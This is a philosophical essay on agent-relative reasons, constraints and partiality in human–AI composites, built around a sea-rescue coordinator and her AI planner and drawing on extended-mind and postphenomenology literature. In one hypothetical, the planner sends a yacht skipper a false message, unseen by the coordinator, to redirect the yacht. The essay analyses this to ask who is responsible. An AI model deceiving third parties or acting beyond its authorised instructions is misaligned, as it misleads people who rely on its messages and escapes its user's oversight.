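# Human–AI composites as bearers of agent-relative reasons

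## What does it mean for a reason to belong to one agent and not another?

In moral philosophy, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. Many reasons apply to anyone able to act on them. If a man is drowning off a quay, a tourist and the harbour master have the same reason to throw him a rope. Other reasons belong to particular people. "She is my daughter" is a reason for the parent and "I gave my word" is a reason for the promiser, but a bystander just as able to help may have neither. Philosophers call the first kind of reason agent-neutral and the second agent-relative.

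When a person and an AI system make a decision together, an agent-relative reason might belong to the person, to the AI system (if it is an agent at all), or to a composite, which is the two acting together, considered as one agent. The person and the system are the composite's members. We can't say whether a composite has agent-relative reasons without first knowing what it means for such a reason to belong to an agent.

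Jeske, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, gives an example in which Peter could buy Mary a dinner that she would enjoy. Her enjoyment is a reason for Peter to buy it, and equally a reason for Paul if he is as well placed to pay. But Peter has a further reason because he is Mary's friend. Paul is not her friend, so he lacks that reason however easily he could buy the dinner. An agent can therefore have both an agent-neutral and an agent-relative reason for the same act.

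Jeske also concludes that distance does not make a reason agent-relative. A person on a river bank ought to help someone who is drowning there, while a person in the next town usually has no such duty. The duty still isn't the bystander's own, because a person in the next town who had a button that started a rescue machine would have the same duty. Location and equipment affect who can act on an agent-neutral reason, but the reason remains neutral. Similarly, a computer that can find a drifting boat faster than any human is in a better position to help, but its speed alone does not give it an agent-relative reason.

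### The rule with a second x

The difference is easiest to see in two rules.

> Every agent x ought to ensure that x does not kill.
>
> Every agent x ought to ensure that killings are as few as possible.

Both rules apply to every agent, but they differ after the words "ensure that". In the rule against killing, x appears again there and stands for whichever agent the opening phrase has picked out. (Logicians say that "every agent x" binds the later x.) Hammerton (2018) applies such a rule to two people in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*. Fred's aim is that Fred does not kill, and Hema's is that Hema does not kill, so Fred could achieve his aim while Hema failed at hers. The rule about keeping killings few has no later x, so Fred and Hema share one aim. If Fred could lower the total by killing somebody himself, that rule would require him to do it.

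The position that x marks is the agent place, and whatever fills it is the bearer of the reason.

A rule can mention personal relationships and still be agent-neutral. "Each agent must care for her children" is agent-relative, because it gives each agent an aim concerning her own children. "Each agent must ensure that children are cared for by their parents" is neutral on Hammerton's account, because it gives a childless stranger and a mother of four the same aim. A reference back to the agent makes a rule agent-relative only if removing it would change what the rule requires. "Every agent x ought to ensure that x ensures that nobody kills" is therefore neutral, since it is equivalent to "Every agent x ought to ensure that nobody kills."

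Hammerton objects to the word "ensure", which he inherited from David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, whose definition he repairs. Suppose Lee shoots at the President, who happens to turn his head at that moment and so survives. Lee has not killed the President, but it would be odd to say that Lee ensured this. Hammerton prefers "act such that", which requires only that what x does is consistent, the world being as it is, with x's not killing. "Ensure" is handier, and it does no harm if read in this weaker sense. The distinction matters for AI systems because "ensuring" suggests taking precautions, and how far a person's own duty not to kill extends to precautions over a machine should be settled by argument rather than by the choice of a verb.

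### Which version of the distinction

Philosophers draw this line in different ways, and Ridge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, counts three main approaches. Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit classify a reason by the general principle behind it, as Hammerton does. Philip Pettit classifies it by the reason itself, which is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it, as in "it is to the advantage of *his* children". On the third approach, a reason is agent-relative if nobody can appreciate it as a reason from a suitably objective standpoint. Ridge thinks this last test leaves too much in dispute. An egoist's reason to promote her own welfare should count as agent-relative without further argument, but philosophers have argued for decades over whether one can appreciate it from an objective standpoint.

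Pettit's test is the closest to ordinary speech, and it works well as a quick check. But many philosophers take reasons to be facts, and a fact stays the same however we describe it. On this view, to use Ridge's example, the fact that a beer now would please me is the same as the fact that a beer at 6:13 p.m. on 17 January 2005 would please MR. The second description has no pronoun referring back to the agent, though the reason is just as self-interested. That reference back remains in the principle, "every agent x has reason to do what pleases x".

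So the principle is the better place to look. A reason is agent-relative when the principle behind it, fully stated, has an x in its content that cannot be eliminated, and agent-neutral otherwise. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, extends Hammerton's definition from rules to reasons in this way. The choice of formulation affects how some borderline cases are classified. Ridge's version of the principle-based approach makes a ban on violent assault agent-neutral if the reason is simply that the act would be an assault. Hammerton's makes it agent-relative, which is the usual classification, though a disputed one.

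An agent-relative reason is as objective as any other, as Alexander and Moore insist in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). The word "relative" can misleadingly suggest a matter of opinion. An agent-relative reason can also be universal, since every parent has a reason to look after his or her own child. A neighbour can see that a parent has this reason without having it, and need not even have a reason to help the parent act on it. Likewise, an AI system might correctly identify that its user has a reason to favour a family member, but it would not follow that the system has that reason.

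### Constraints and partiality

Two kinds of agent-relative reason matter most for composites. One is a constraint, which is a reason against doing a certain kind of act oneself, even to prevent others from doing more of it. In Schuessler's example, the duty is not to lie, rather than to ensure that as few people as possible lie. Suppose a shop assistant could stop two colleagues from lying to customers by telling the colleagues one lie. A constraint against lying still counts against telling it, even though there would be fewer lies overall.

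Constraints are typical of deontology, the family of moral theories on which some choices are wrong even when their results are better. *On Defending Deontology* (1998), by McNaughton and Rawling, points out that constraints need not be absolute. Someone can believe in them and still accept lying or killing in a dire emergency, provided they think that making the world slightly better is not enough to justify either.

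Norms written for artificial agents also include constraints. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) has an appendix with a constitution, a written set of norms, for a "deontological agent". Its ninth article forbids agents to violate moral constraints "even to prevent similar or greater violations by others". The article distinguishes an agent's own violations from those of others, but its wording does not settle whether an AI system is the agent alone or only together with the person who uses it. If the agent includes the user, the user's violations are the agent's own rather than violations by "others".

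Partiality is the extra weight an agent gives to those with whom it has a special relationship. If a person's sister and a stranger both need help and there is time to help only one, most people think it right to help the sister. *The ethics of partiality* (Lange, 2022) distinguishes the view that morality permits the person to put the sister first from the view that morality requires it. On the second view, the requirement can hold even when the stranger's need is more urgent. If the stranger has a brother and he is the one choosing whom to help, the same principle favours the stranger.

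Someone who accepts only agent-neutral reasons can recommend much of the same conduct. People know their relatives well and can often help them more efficiently than they can help strangers, so the world may go best if everyone looks after their own. Jeske replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if a stranger would gain one more unit of good than a friend would, and there were no further effects, agent-neutral reasons would favor helping the stranger. Agent-relative reasons for partiality have weight whether or not partiality is an efficient way to do good.

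### The dispatch case

Ana coordinates a sea-rescue station that has one boat. She and an AI planner decide together where to send it. The planner makes proposals based on distress signals, currents and weather. Ana questions them and adds what she knows about the coast, and the order goes out once this exchange has produced a destination. One night two strangers are adrift in one place and Ana's brother is adrift in another. The boat can reach only one place in time.

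A model case is Rescue Mission, from Dietz's (2021) *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity*. Two people are about to save two strangers when one rescuer learns that her own child is in danger elsewhere. Dietz argues that she ought to save her child, but that the pair as a group ought to save the strangers. She has a special reason to save the child because it is hers, and Dietz assumes that the group has no such tie.

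The dispatch case has three candidates for the agent place, and we can apply two principles to each. The neutral principle is that every agent x ought to ensure that as many people as possible survive, and the partial principle is that every agent x ought to give special weight to the survival of x's own brother.

The verdict may change with x even though the circumstances stay the same. If x is Ana, both principles apply, and they conflict. If x is the planner, supposing a planner can be x at all, the partial principle does not apply, because the planner has no brother. Only the number of lives matters then, and it favours saving the strangers. If x is Ana and the planner together, the answer depends on whether a composite can have a brother through one of its members. If it cannot, the verdict is the same as for Dietz's group. If it can, the brother gets extra weight again, perhaps as much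 as when Ana was the agent.

The neutral principle is much less sensitive to who bears the reason. It gives Ana, the planner and the composite the same aim, so the only remaining question is what each can do. A composite might well be able to do more than Ana alone, which would change which acts serve the aim but not the aim itself. Anyone who thought that all moral reasons were agent-neutral could therefore treat the question of who bears them as purely practical.

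One assumption of the case is that two lives count for more than one, other things equal, which Taurek denies in *Should the Numbers Count*. He would save a friend before five strangers, and his reason would be that the man is a friend. If no friend were among them, he would toss a coin, even between fifty people and one. Yet his view also makes the verdict vary with x, since Ana could favour her brother, while an agent with no ties to anyone in the water would have no reason to prefer either place.

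Ana's job is more awkward for the example, because a coordinator's duty to her station is itself agent-relative. Dietz adapted Rescue Mission from David Copp's example of an outlaw group holding a prime minister's child hostage. Several objections to Copp depended on a prime minister's duties, and Dietz's version includes no such office. To keep Ana's duty from deciding the case, suppose that the station has no rule about relatives and that nobody can take over from her that night.

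No one in the case kills anyone, either. Whoever the boat does not reach will drown, but Alexander and Moore report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many deontologists treat failing to prevent a death quite differently from causing one. As it stands, the case is about partiality. A constraint against killing would apply only if reaching one of the places meant, say, running down a swimmer.

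### Acting, having the reason, and taking the blame

"Who is the agent here?" can mean who acts, who has the reason, or who is to blame. These questions are easy to confuse because in ordinary cases the same person is the answer to all three. In the dispatch case, they can have different answers.

Who sent the boat depends on what counts as acting. Among the deontologists whom Alexander and Moore survey, some require an intention, others a willed movement that causes the result, and others both. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* uses a much weaker standard, on which something performs a moral action if it causes effects that people can evaluate as morally right or wrong. The planner easily meets this standard, but that tells us little about reasons, because the standard is so weak. The paper also adopts it only for the sake of discussion, without claiming that it is correct.

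An agent can have a reason without acting on it. If Ana agrees to send the boat to the strangers, she still has a reason to save her brother, and she may regret for years not acting on it. Groups may have reasons too. Dietz argues in *What We Together Ought to Do* that some reasons apply to us as a group, in addition to those that apply to each of us. His groups consist of people, so extending the idea to a group in which one member is a program requires further argument.

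Blame requires more than having a reason or taking part in an act. Schuessler distinguishes attributability, where an act is the kind of thing a person might in principle be held responsible for, from accountability, where a particular moral scheme does hold the person responsible. If a shop assistant knowingly lets her colleagues go on lying, that is attributable to her, but on Schuessler's deontological scheme she is not accountable for it if only a lie of her own could have stopped them. Suppose a false distress signal had sent the boat to an empty stretch of water. Ana would have taken part in sending it there, and she had good reason to send it elsewhere, but it would be unfair to blame her if she had no way of spotting the error. Even if the composite was the bearer of the reason that night, that would not settle whether anyone could blame the composite, or whether doing so would take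 any blame off Ana.

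## Do a person's moral constraints cover what an AI tool does for them?

A constraint forbids Ana to do certain things herself, so what it covers depends on what counts as Ana doing something. It clearly covers what she does with an oar, but an AI planner that composes and sends messages without her is a harder case. Some philosophers hold that a person's agency can include equipment outside the body, a view called extended agency. They would first ask whether the planner is separate from Ana at all.

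### Otto's notebook

The view grew out of an argument about thinking. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about 300, and players often press it just to see whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare the button with an imaginary brain implant that rotates shapes equally fast. We would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job outside the skull, and we can't exclude its work for that reason alone, because the dispute is about whether thinking stops at the skull.

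Gertler, a critic of the argument, separates this claim about processing from a more contentious one about belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. On their view, a twin of Otto's who was identical to him inside the skin, but whose notebook listed 51st Street, would have a different belief.

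Not every note qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. Where the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

They call the last feature arguable, since people might acquire beliefs subliminally. Access also doesn't have to be constant. Otto showers without his notebook, but that needn't mean he loses his beliefs, just as Inga doesn't lose hers when she falls asleep.

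Clark and Chalmers then conclude that if the notebook holds some of the beliefs that make Otto who he is, Otto himself is an extended system, part organism and part notebook. In the rule that every agent x ought not to lie, x is still Otto, even if he includes more than we thought. He has the same relatives and has made the same promises. If Ana's planner were part of her in this way, the two would not form a composite distinct from Ana. She would simply include the planner, and the man in the water would still be her brother.

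The argument also does not extend to action. Otto's notebook holds an address, but Otto still has to walk there himself. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can hold part of one's mind. For example, a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a regular customer's beliefs about which dishes she likes. If that waiter lies to his manager, the customer has not lied, even though he holds some of her beliefs. So the planner's acts are not Ana's merely because it shares in her thinking.

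### The car and the rope

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, applies the idea to action. He assumes that moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that carried it out. If an act needs several participants, human or not, the subject consists of all of them. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, the subject is the student together with the database, hardware and software. Responsibility therefore lies with the person and the equipment as a whole, which Hanson calls joint responsibility.

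Hanson's test case is a murder in which one man provokes the victim into chasing him into the street and another runs the victim down with a car. Hanson argues that the car shares responsibility with the men, though it isn't responsible by itself. He grants the objection that only the men had a choice and were aware of the consequences. But he replies that responsibility also requires the deed to have taken place, and the men and the car did it together. He treats good deeds the same way. If one rescuer goes down a well on a rope to reach a toddler and another pulls them both up, there is a rescue to take credit for only because they had the rope.

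This is too quick an inference from what an act needs to who performs it. The murder needed a victim and the rescue needed a toddler, and neither is part of the agent. Hanson grants in a footnote that, strictly speaking, petrol, weather and road conditions also belong to the extended agency, and he leaves out whatever is trivial or constant. But that sorts the participants by how much they matter to the outcome, and something can matter a great deal without being part of the agent.

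Hanson has a better argument against people who say that a tool is only a cause. We can give the tool causal responsibility and the person moral responsibility only if we can tell their contributions apart, and with systems that learn, we may not be able to. He mentions Tierra, a program that simulated evolution and produced parasites, and then hosts immune to them, which its programmer had not been able to predict. He answers the objection that this difficulty is merely practical by saying that we treat individual people in the same way. Genes, childhood, training and impulse all shape what someone does, and we hold the whole person responsible without sorting them out. This argument fits the choice of destination in the dispatch case, where Ana and the planner may have gone back and forth so often that nobody could say whose idea it was. It fits less well where we can tell from a log that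 the planner wrote a message by itself.

Hanson also points out that one woman's responsibility grows as she moves from a bicycle to a car and then, as President, to the power to order a nuclear attack. Because the woman is the same, he infers that the responsible subject must be different each time. A simpler explanation is that she can do more damage. In the previous section, a button that started a rescue machine gave a distant person the same duty as a bystander without creating a new agent. Hanson's own story of a father warning his daughter as he hands her the car keys also suggests that the responsible agent is the daughter herself, because only she can take the advice.

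Still, Hanson proposes a candidate for the agent, which Clark and Chalmers do not. His candidate is the person together with the equipment, a subject that forms for a task and dissolves afterwards. (He draws on Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that moral agency is distributed across people and artefacts.) Its short life limits the reasons it could have. If it exists only for one night's dispatch, it is hard to see how a promise from the week before could bind it.

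### Would the planner pass Otto's test?

Ana always consults the planner before sending the boat, and its proposals are on the screen in front of her, so it meets the conditions of constant use and ready access. But she questions its proposals rather than endorsing them automatically. She can't have endorsed them in the past either, because a forecast of where a raft will drift by 3 a.m. did not exist until the planner produced it. Generative systems mostly produce new information like this, unlike a notebook, which holds what its owner wrote in it.

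Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, maintains that humans by nature build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources. That may be true of people in general without settling whether a particular person has incorporated a particular system. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, think people usually have not done so with language models. These models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, so a sensible user checks their output, whereas Otto relies on his notebook without checking it. A well-used language model therefore fails the classical conditions for extended mind, and they conclude that "it is consulted, not extended".

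Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of "AI extenders", which they take from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold (2019). An AI extender adds to what a person can do while coupled to that person, who need not endorse its output automatically. Unlike a notebook, it adapts and has considerable abilities of its own. As a result, users may lose some of their unaided skill, become dependent on the extender, or be manipulated through it. Ana's planner fits the description of an extender, but that does not settle whether Ana is the one doing what the planner does.

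Automatic endorsement would be a strange test of moral ownership. A coordinator who passed on every message unread would meet it better than one who read each message before sending it, yet the coordinator who reads and approves a false message has more clearly told a lie.

The automatic endorsement condition may be too strict even for minds. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, an online post, describes Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. Dotto's memory still seems to be his own. If it is, part of a person's mind can lack automatic endorsement, and it would be unfair to require it of a device. A defender of the condition could reply that Dotto has the memory but not the belief, since he won't act on it. That seems right to me whichever theory of mind is correct, because the condition is a test of whether a piece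 of information is a belief. A system could therefore be part of Ana's equipment for thinking even if its forecasts were not among her beliefs.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that we should model AI as part of the self. They think safety comes from designing the person and the system to regulate each other, and can't be achieved by controlling the system from outside. But they leave goals and moral judgement to the human, and warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people unreflectively hand over the authority to judge. Ana and the planner become less like Otto and his notebook as they correct each other more. Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, similarly relates the use of several models to extended cognition but holds the human researcher answerable for the final conclusion.

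*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coins the word "midtended" for work that falls between what a person steers from within and what an extended process contributes from outside. If Ana began a radio message and the planner completed her sentence, the result might be midtended, and she would at least have been present while it took shape.

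### When nobody is consulting the tool

Increasingly, an AI tool can work without a person present. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Margondai and colleagues quote measurements published in 2025, in which the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. The tasks were mainly in software and research engineering. Margondai and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the horizon is about a quarter as long if the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

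These figures do not measure how long a system runs unattended, since a model may finish a task much faster than a person, and it fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. Sea rescue also differs from software work. But a system that can finish long tasks without help could plausibly handle a night's radio traffic while Ana did something else.

The conditions from Otto's case don't fit such a system well, because they describe someone consulting something. The notebook affects the world only through Otto, who reads it and then acts. The planner can send a message to another vessel without going through Ana, and she can't endorse or reject a message she never reads.

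Clark has written that human cognition stays centred on the organism even when it extends beyond it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review article, quotes his description of the organism as "currently the most active element", but challenges the idea that a biological agent must be at the centre. It also considers the reverse arrangement, in which a human being extends a machine's cognition. That may be the more accurate description of a night when the planner conducts a hundred exchanges and refers one of them to Ana, in which case it would be odd to call the planner a part of Ana.

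Ana can endorse only the planner's general way of working in advance. That is more like giving someone a job than trusting her own memory.

### The message Ana never saw

Suppose the station's boat is on its way to the two strangers, and a yacht is also searching for them in the dark. The planner calculates that the yacht would do more good near Ana's brother. It sends the yacht's skipper a message saying that the boat has picked the strangers up, although the boat is still ten minutes away, and the skipper turns towards the brother. Ana has let the planner handle messages to other vessels, but she did not see this one. The message may have raised the expected number of survivors, and if so, the neutral principle favours sending it. A constraint against lying still counts against sending it if Ana was the one who lied.

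If the planner is part of Ana, it seems that she lied, and in a sense she may even have done so knowingly. The planner's position data showed that the boat had not arrived. If those data play the same role for Ana as the notebook does for Otto, then she believed that the boat had not arrived and told the skipper that it had. Clark and Chalmers need not accept this conclusion, because Ana never endorsed the data, and they leave open whether Otto believes what somebody else has slipped into his notebook.

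But the argument has a problem even if the planner passes every test for being part of Ana. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks out, the leg is the patient's, but the patient has not kicked the doctor. Hanson retells Abraham Lincoln's story of a soldier who claimed to have a brave heart but cowardly legs that ran away with him. The excuse is funny because we assume that the soldier decided to run. Ana made no such decision about the message. To show that the planner's act is hers, we need to link it to her will as well as show that the planner is part of her.

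The extended mind thesis is more persuasive about what other people may do to a device. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment might sometimes matter as much as interfering with their person. In *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?* (2016), J. Adam Carter and S. Orestis Palermos argue that if minds do extend into devices, our idea of personal assault should include intentional harm to a device that its owner has suitably integrated. Heersmink (2015), in *Extended mind and cognitive enhancement*, treats tampering with Otto's notebook as equivalent to tampering with information in his brain. On his view, a device's moral status rises with how much its user depends on it and how closely the two are integrated. Some people with Alzheimer's disease label the doors and objects in their homes and keep important things in plain view. Moving these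 people out of their homes, he says, literally reduces their capacity to remember.

By that measure, wrecking Ana's planner would be a lesser injury to her, since she could still read a chart, and the people in the water would have the greater complaint. Whether damaging something injures a person is also a separate question from whether what it does is her act. Breaking someone's leg is an assault whether or not she has ever kicked anyone. Suppose a hacker broke into the planner and made it send the false message. If the planner is part of Ana and everything a part of her does is her act, the hacker would have both assaulted her and made her a liar. It is much more natural to say that the hacker lied using her equipment.

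### Speaking for Ana

One could also argue that the message is Ana's because she authorised the planner to speak for her. In *Proxy Agency in Collective Action*, Kirk Ludwig (2014) analyses how a group can announce something through a spokesperson. The spokesperson has a role in which her utterance counts as the group's announcement, and Ludwig explains this by the agency of the group's members. The planner didn't accept a role as a spokesperson does, but that may not matter, since the owner of a vending machine sells drinks through it even though the machine hasn't accepted a role either.

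On this view, the skipper can treat the message as the station's word and complain to the station that it was false, but it does not follow that Ana lied. A company can make a false announcement without its directors lying, if the spokesperson misled them too. Whether Ana lied depends largely on what she authorised. If she told the planner to say whatever would get vessels to where they were needed, she accepted deception in advance, and the lie is hers even though she never saw the wording. If she told it to pass on accurate positions, the message went beyond what she authorised. Many real instructions are vaguer than either of these, and experiments on delegated dishonesty suggest that vagueness can be convenient for the person giving them.

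It may also be unclear whom the planner acts for. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that can't bear responsibility itself decides on behalf of people. These might be "low-level" agents, such as its user or the person whose job it does, or "high-level" agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control the choices of many systems at once.

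One of Thoma's examples is a rescue coordination centre that can send a team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team would certainly save one person. At the second, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, which averages 1.5 people saved. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would still choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer settles a hundred independent choices of this kind at once, the cautious policy saves 100 people, while the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. A planner acting for Ana might therefore be cautious, while one acting for its designer should take the gamble. Thoma concludes that we have to choose one perspective before we can frame the decision.

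The constraint against lying raises a similar problem. Ana can refuse to send a particular false message, but a designer who sets the rules for thousands of planners may have no setting that eliminates false messages. If all of these messages count as the designer's lies, every option involves lying, and a constraint against lying even to prevent lies by others gives the designer little help in choosing.

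Thoma also distinguishes between the perspective from which we frame a choice and responsibility for that choice. Designers could build a planner to follow their best estimate of Ana's values without giving her any control over it. The planner would then choose on her behalf, but much of the responsibility would stay with the designers. So a system can act for someone without their authorisation, and the message is Ana's by authorisation only if she had some say in how the planner would behave.

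### Harm that a machine decides on

The remaining possibility is that the message was a separate event, which Ana caused or allowed by switching the planner on and giving it access to the radio. On this view, she did not lie, so the constraint against lying does not cover what happened. She may have been careless, though, and other duties would apply to her, such as testing the planner properly and reading its log.

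The choice between these accounts matters in practice. Suppose the planner replaced a radio operator who told five lies a year, and it sends one unpredictable false message a year. If the message is a separate event, Ana has reduced deceptions from five to one. If it is her own lie because the planner is part of her, she has prevented five lies by somebody else by telling one herself, and a constraint against lying counts against that. I doubt that many deontologists would tell her to bring the operator back. The authorisation view also gives the more sensible answer, that she may keep the planner, as long as she never authorised the false message.

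"Caused or allowed" may still be too crude for systems that make their own decisions. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) discusses self-driving cars and autonomous weapons whose algorithms decide whether to harm people and whom to harm. She argues that such systems have a kind of agency but no moral duties in any conventional sense, because they can't recognise moral reasons as moral reasons. The difficulty is that if violating a right means breaching a duty, and neither the machine nor any human has breached one, nobody seems to have wronged the person the machine killed.

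Eggert considers three responses and finds none satisfying. The first compares the victim to someone struck by lightning, which treats people's rights too lightly. The second follows Judith Thomson in allowing that something other than a moral agent can violate a right, but this is hard to reconcile with the assumption that only responsible agents are subject to moral constraints. The third is that engineers program the machine to behave as though it had duties. Eggert objects that complying with a duty involves knowing that one has it and caring about getting the decision right.

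Eggert suggests that "autonomising" might be a third mode of agency, beside doing and allowing. It would carry the moral weight of doing harm while keeping the distinction between what we do and what happens. She offers this as a starting point and does not say how the two parts would combine. In Ana's case, we would focus on the moment she handed over the radio. It would be a stretch to say that she allowed the false message, since she had no chance to stop it, but she certainly did hand over the radio.

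We also can't assume that a machine may do whatever its user may do. A driver may usually save her own life rather than the lives of several strangers, but a state must value all its citizens' lives equally. If the state regulates the software of self-driving cars, it might therefore have to forbid the cars to favour their passengers in ways that the passengers may favour themselves. Eggert calls this the problem of partiality. By the same reasoning, Ana might not be permitted to set the planner to put her brother first, even if she may do so herself.

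In Eggert's most troubling case, by contrast, using a robot might remove part of what makes an act wrong. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Suppose it is wrong partly because a moral agent is using someone in that way. A robot is not a moral agent, so that part of the wrong would be missing if the robot did the pushing. Eggert asks whether it would then be permissible for the robot to push him, and for us to put the robot on the bridge. She proposes relying on rules that protect the potential victims, such as a rule that weapons must never kill civilians.

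The case is less puzzling if we consider the person who put the robot on the bridge. If she put it there to push the man off, she is using him just as she would if she had installed a trapdoor. She is an agent and intends the result, so the constraint covers her plan whether or not it applies to the robot. We could say the same of Ana if she had set up the planner to deceive skippers. If she set it up carefully and the deception surprised her, she has not broken the constraint against lying, but the skipper still has a claim to the truth. Once Ana reads the log, she can tell the skipper that the strangers may not be safe. If she lets him go on believing that they are, she can no longer say that the deception is only the planner's.

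## Do a person and a technology form a single intentional subject?

Accounts of extended agency start with Ana and add the planner. Philosophers in another tradition start with the relation between a person and the world, and examine how a device that comes between them affects it. Some of them conclude that moral agency belongs to the person and the device together.

The central term, intentionality, has two meanings. In ethics it usually means the ability to form intentions, such as Ana's intention to send the boat north. In phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, it means being directed at something, as people always are when they see or think. In this sense Ana can be directed at a light on the water without intending to do anything about it.

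Postphenomenology studies how technologies shape that directedness. Its founder, Don Ihde, described four relations between people and devices, which *Cyborg intentionality* (Verbeek, 2008) illustrates with everyday objects. In an embodiment relation, we look through a device and hardly notice it, as with glasses. In a hermeneutic relation, we interpret what a device shows, as when we read a number on a thermometer rather than feel the cold. In an alterity relation, we deal with the device directly, as with a cash machine. In a background relation, a device such as an air conditioner runs while we attend to something else. Ana has a hermeneutic relation with her planner when she reads its forecast and an alterity relation when she types a question.

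### Three kinds of directedness

Verbeek thinks Ihde's list omits cases in which the device contributes more, and he distinguishes three kinds of intentionality. The arrow in his schemas means "is directed at".

| Kind | Schema | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mediated | (human – technology) → world | Glasses |
| Hybrid | (human/technology) → world | A microchip implanted to improve vision |
| Composite | human → (technology → world) | A camera with an exposure of several hours |

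With glasses, we can still tell the eyes' contribution from the lenses'. An implant alters the body itself, and Verbeek holds that we can no longer separate what the body contributes from what the technology contributes, so a new entity does the seeing. He puts antidepressants and pacemakers in the same category.

In composite intentionality, the device has a directedness of its own, and the person is directed at the result. Verbeek uses "directedness" here to mean only that the device responds to particular aspects of the world. A sound recorder, for instance, picks up background noise that a listener in the same room ignores. The Dutch photographer Wouter Hooijmans leaves his shutter open for hours by starlight, so his pictures show lasting things but not passing animals or ripples on a lake. The Dutch group De Realisten makes stereographic photographs of objects with the same shape but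 different materials, such as wood and bronze. Viewers using 3D equipment see a solid, realistic object that does not exist.

The kind of intentionality involved depends on how a device is used as well as on the device itself. Someone who looks at a distant ship through a camera's viewfinder is using the camera much as she would use binoculars, and this is mediated intentionality.

Verbeek's "composite intentionality" is also a narrower idea than that of a composite, whose members act together. Composite intentionality is one way a person can perceive the world with a device, and she can have it without acting, as when she looks at one of Hooijmans's photographs.

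### Where a language-model assistant fits

A language-model assistant fits the composite kind best. It produces text from patterns in its training data and the user's input, and the user attends to its account of the world. When Ana reads a forecast, the schema is Ana → (planner → sea). She looks at the planner's output, whereas she would look through a pair of glasses, and the planner has not changed her body as an implant would have.

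Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) argue in *Incorporating Machine-Others* that people incorporate language models in two ways, by gaining skills from them as from a tool and by taking on their ways of using language. A coordinator who had picked up her AI planner's phrasing would keep using some of it after she logged off. But they deny that a person and a language model make sense of the world together in the full sense, which on their theory requires two autonomous participants. A language model doesn't qualify as autonomous because people have to run and maintain it, and the standard that shaped it in training came from outside. Anyone who thinks that a system could have aims of its own without being alive or maintaining itself will find this argument less persuasive.

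Cuffari and colleagues also report a useful distinction by Robert Clowes. People stand in a third-person relation to an AI assistant, a first-person relation to an AI extension of themselves, and a second-person relation to an AI companion. Only the first-person relation suggests a single subject. One system could be all three in a night if Ana gave it a chart to update, drafted a message with it and complained to it about the weather.

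The schema for composite intentionality suggests two subjects, not one. The implant is on the person's side of the arrow, but the camera and the planner are on the other side, among the things the person is directed at. A hunter watching a dog that has scented a bird fits the same schema, hunter → (dog → bird). The hunter learns a great deal from the dog and could not have found the bird without it, but the two do not make up a third perceiver. So composite intentionality, the kind that best fits AI, gives the least support to a single subject, despite its name.

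The schemas also have no arrow for deciding or acting. They describe how Ana learns where her brother is, and would be the same if she then went home.

Hybrid intentionality is a better candidate. Verbeek gives an example in his chapter for Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). A Dutch man with Parkinson's disease received deep brain stimulation, in which an electrode activates part of the brain. His symptoms improved markedly, but he lost his inhibitions, began extramarital relationships and overspent. He did not realise how he had changed until doctors switched the stimulator off, which left him bedridden again. While it was off, he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have it on and be protected from himself. Verbeek attributes the man's intentions under stimulation to a hybrid entity, half human and half technology.

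If a new entity had appeared, though, it would have made no marriage vows, and its affairs would not have been extramarital. We call them extramarital because we assume the same man was married throughout. He assumed this too, since he would have had no reason to arrange a hospital bed for somebody else. The stimulator may well make him less blameworthy, but he still broke his own vows. So even when a device and a brain have physically merged, it is more natural to say that a person has changed than that a new bearer of reasons has appeared.

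### The gun and the gunman

The move from perception to action owes much to the French sociologist Bruno Latour. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he argues that when a man holds a gun, the actor is a third thing, the citizen-gun. Picking up the gun changes both the man and the gun. Someone who only wanted to hurt his enemy may find, once armed, that he wants to kill him. Latour therefore rejects both the slogan that guns kill people, which makes the weapon responsible, and the slogan that people kill people, which makes it a neutral tool.

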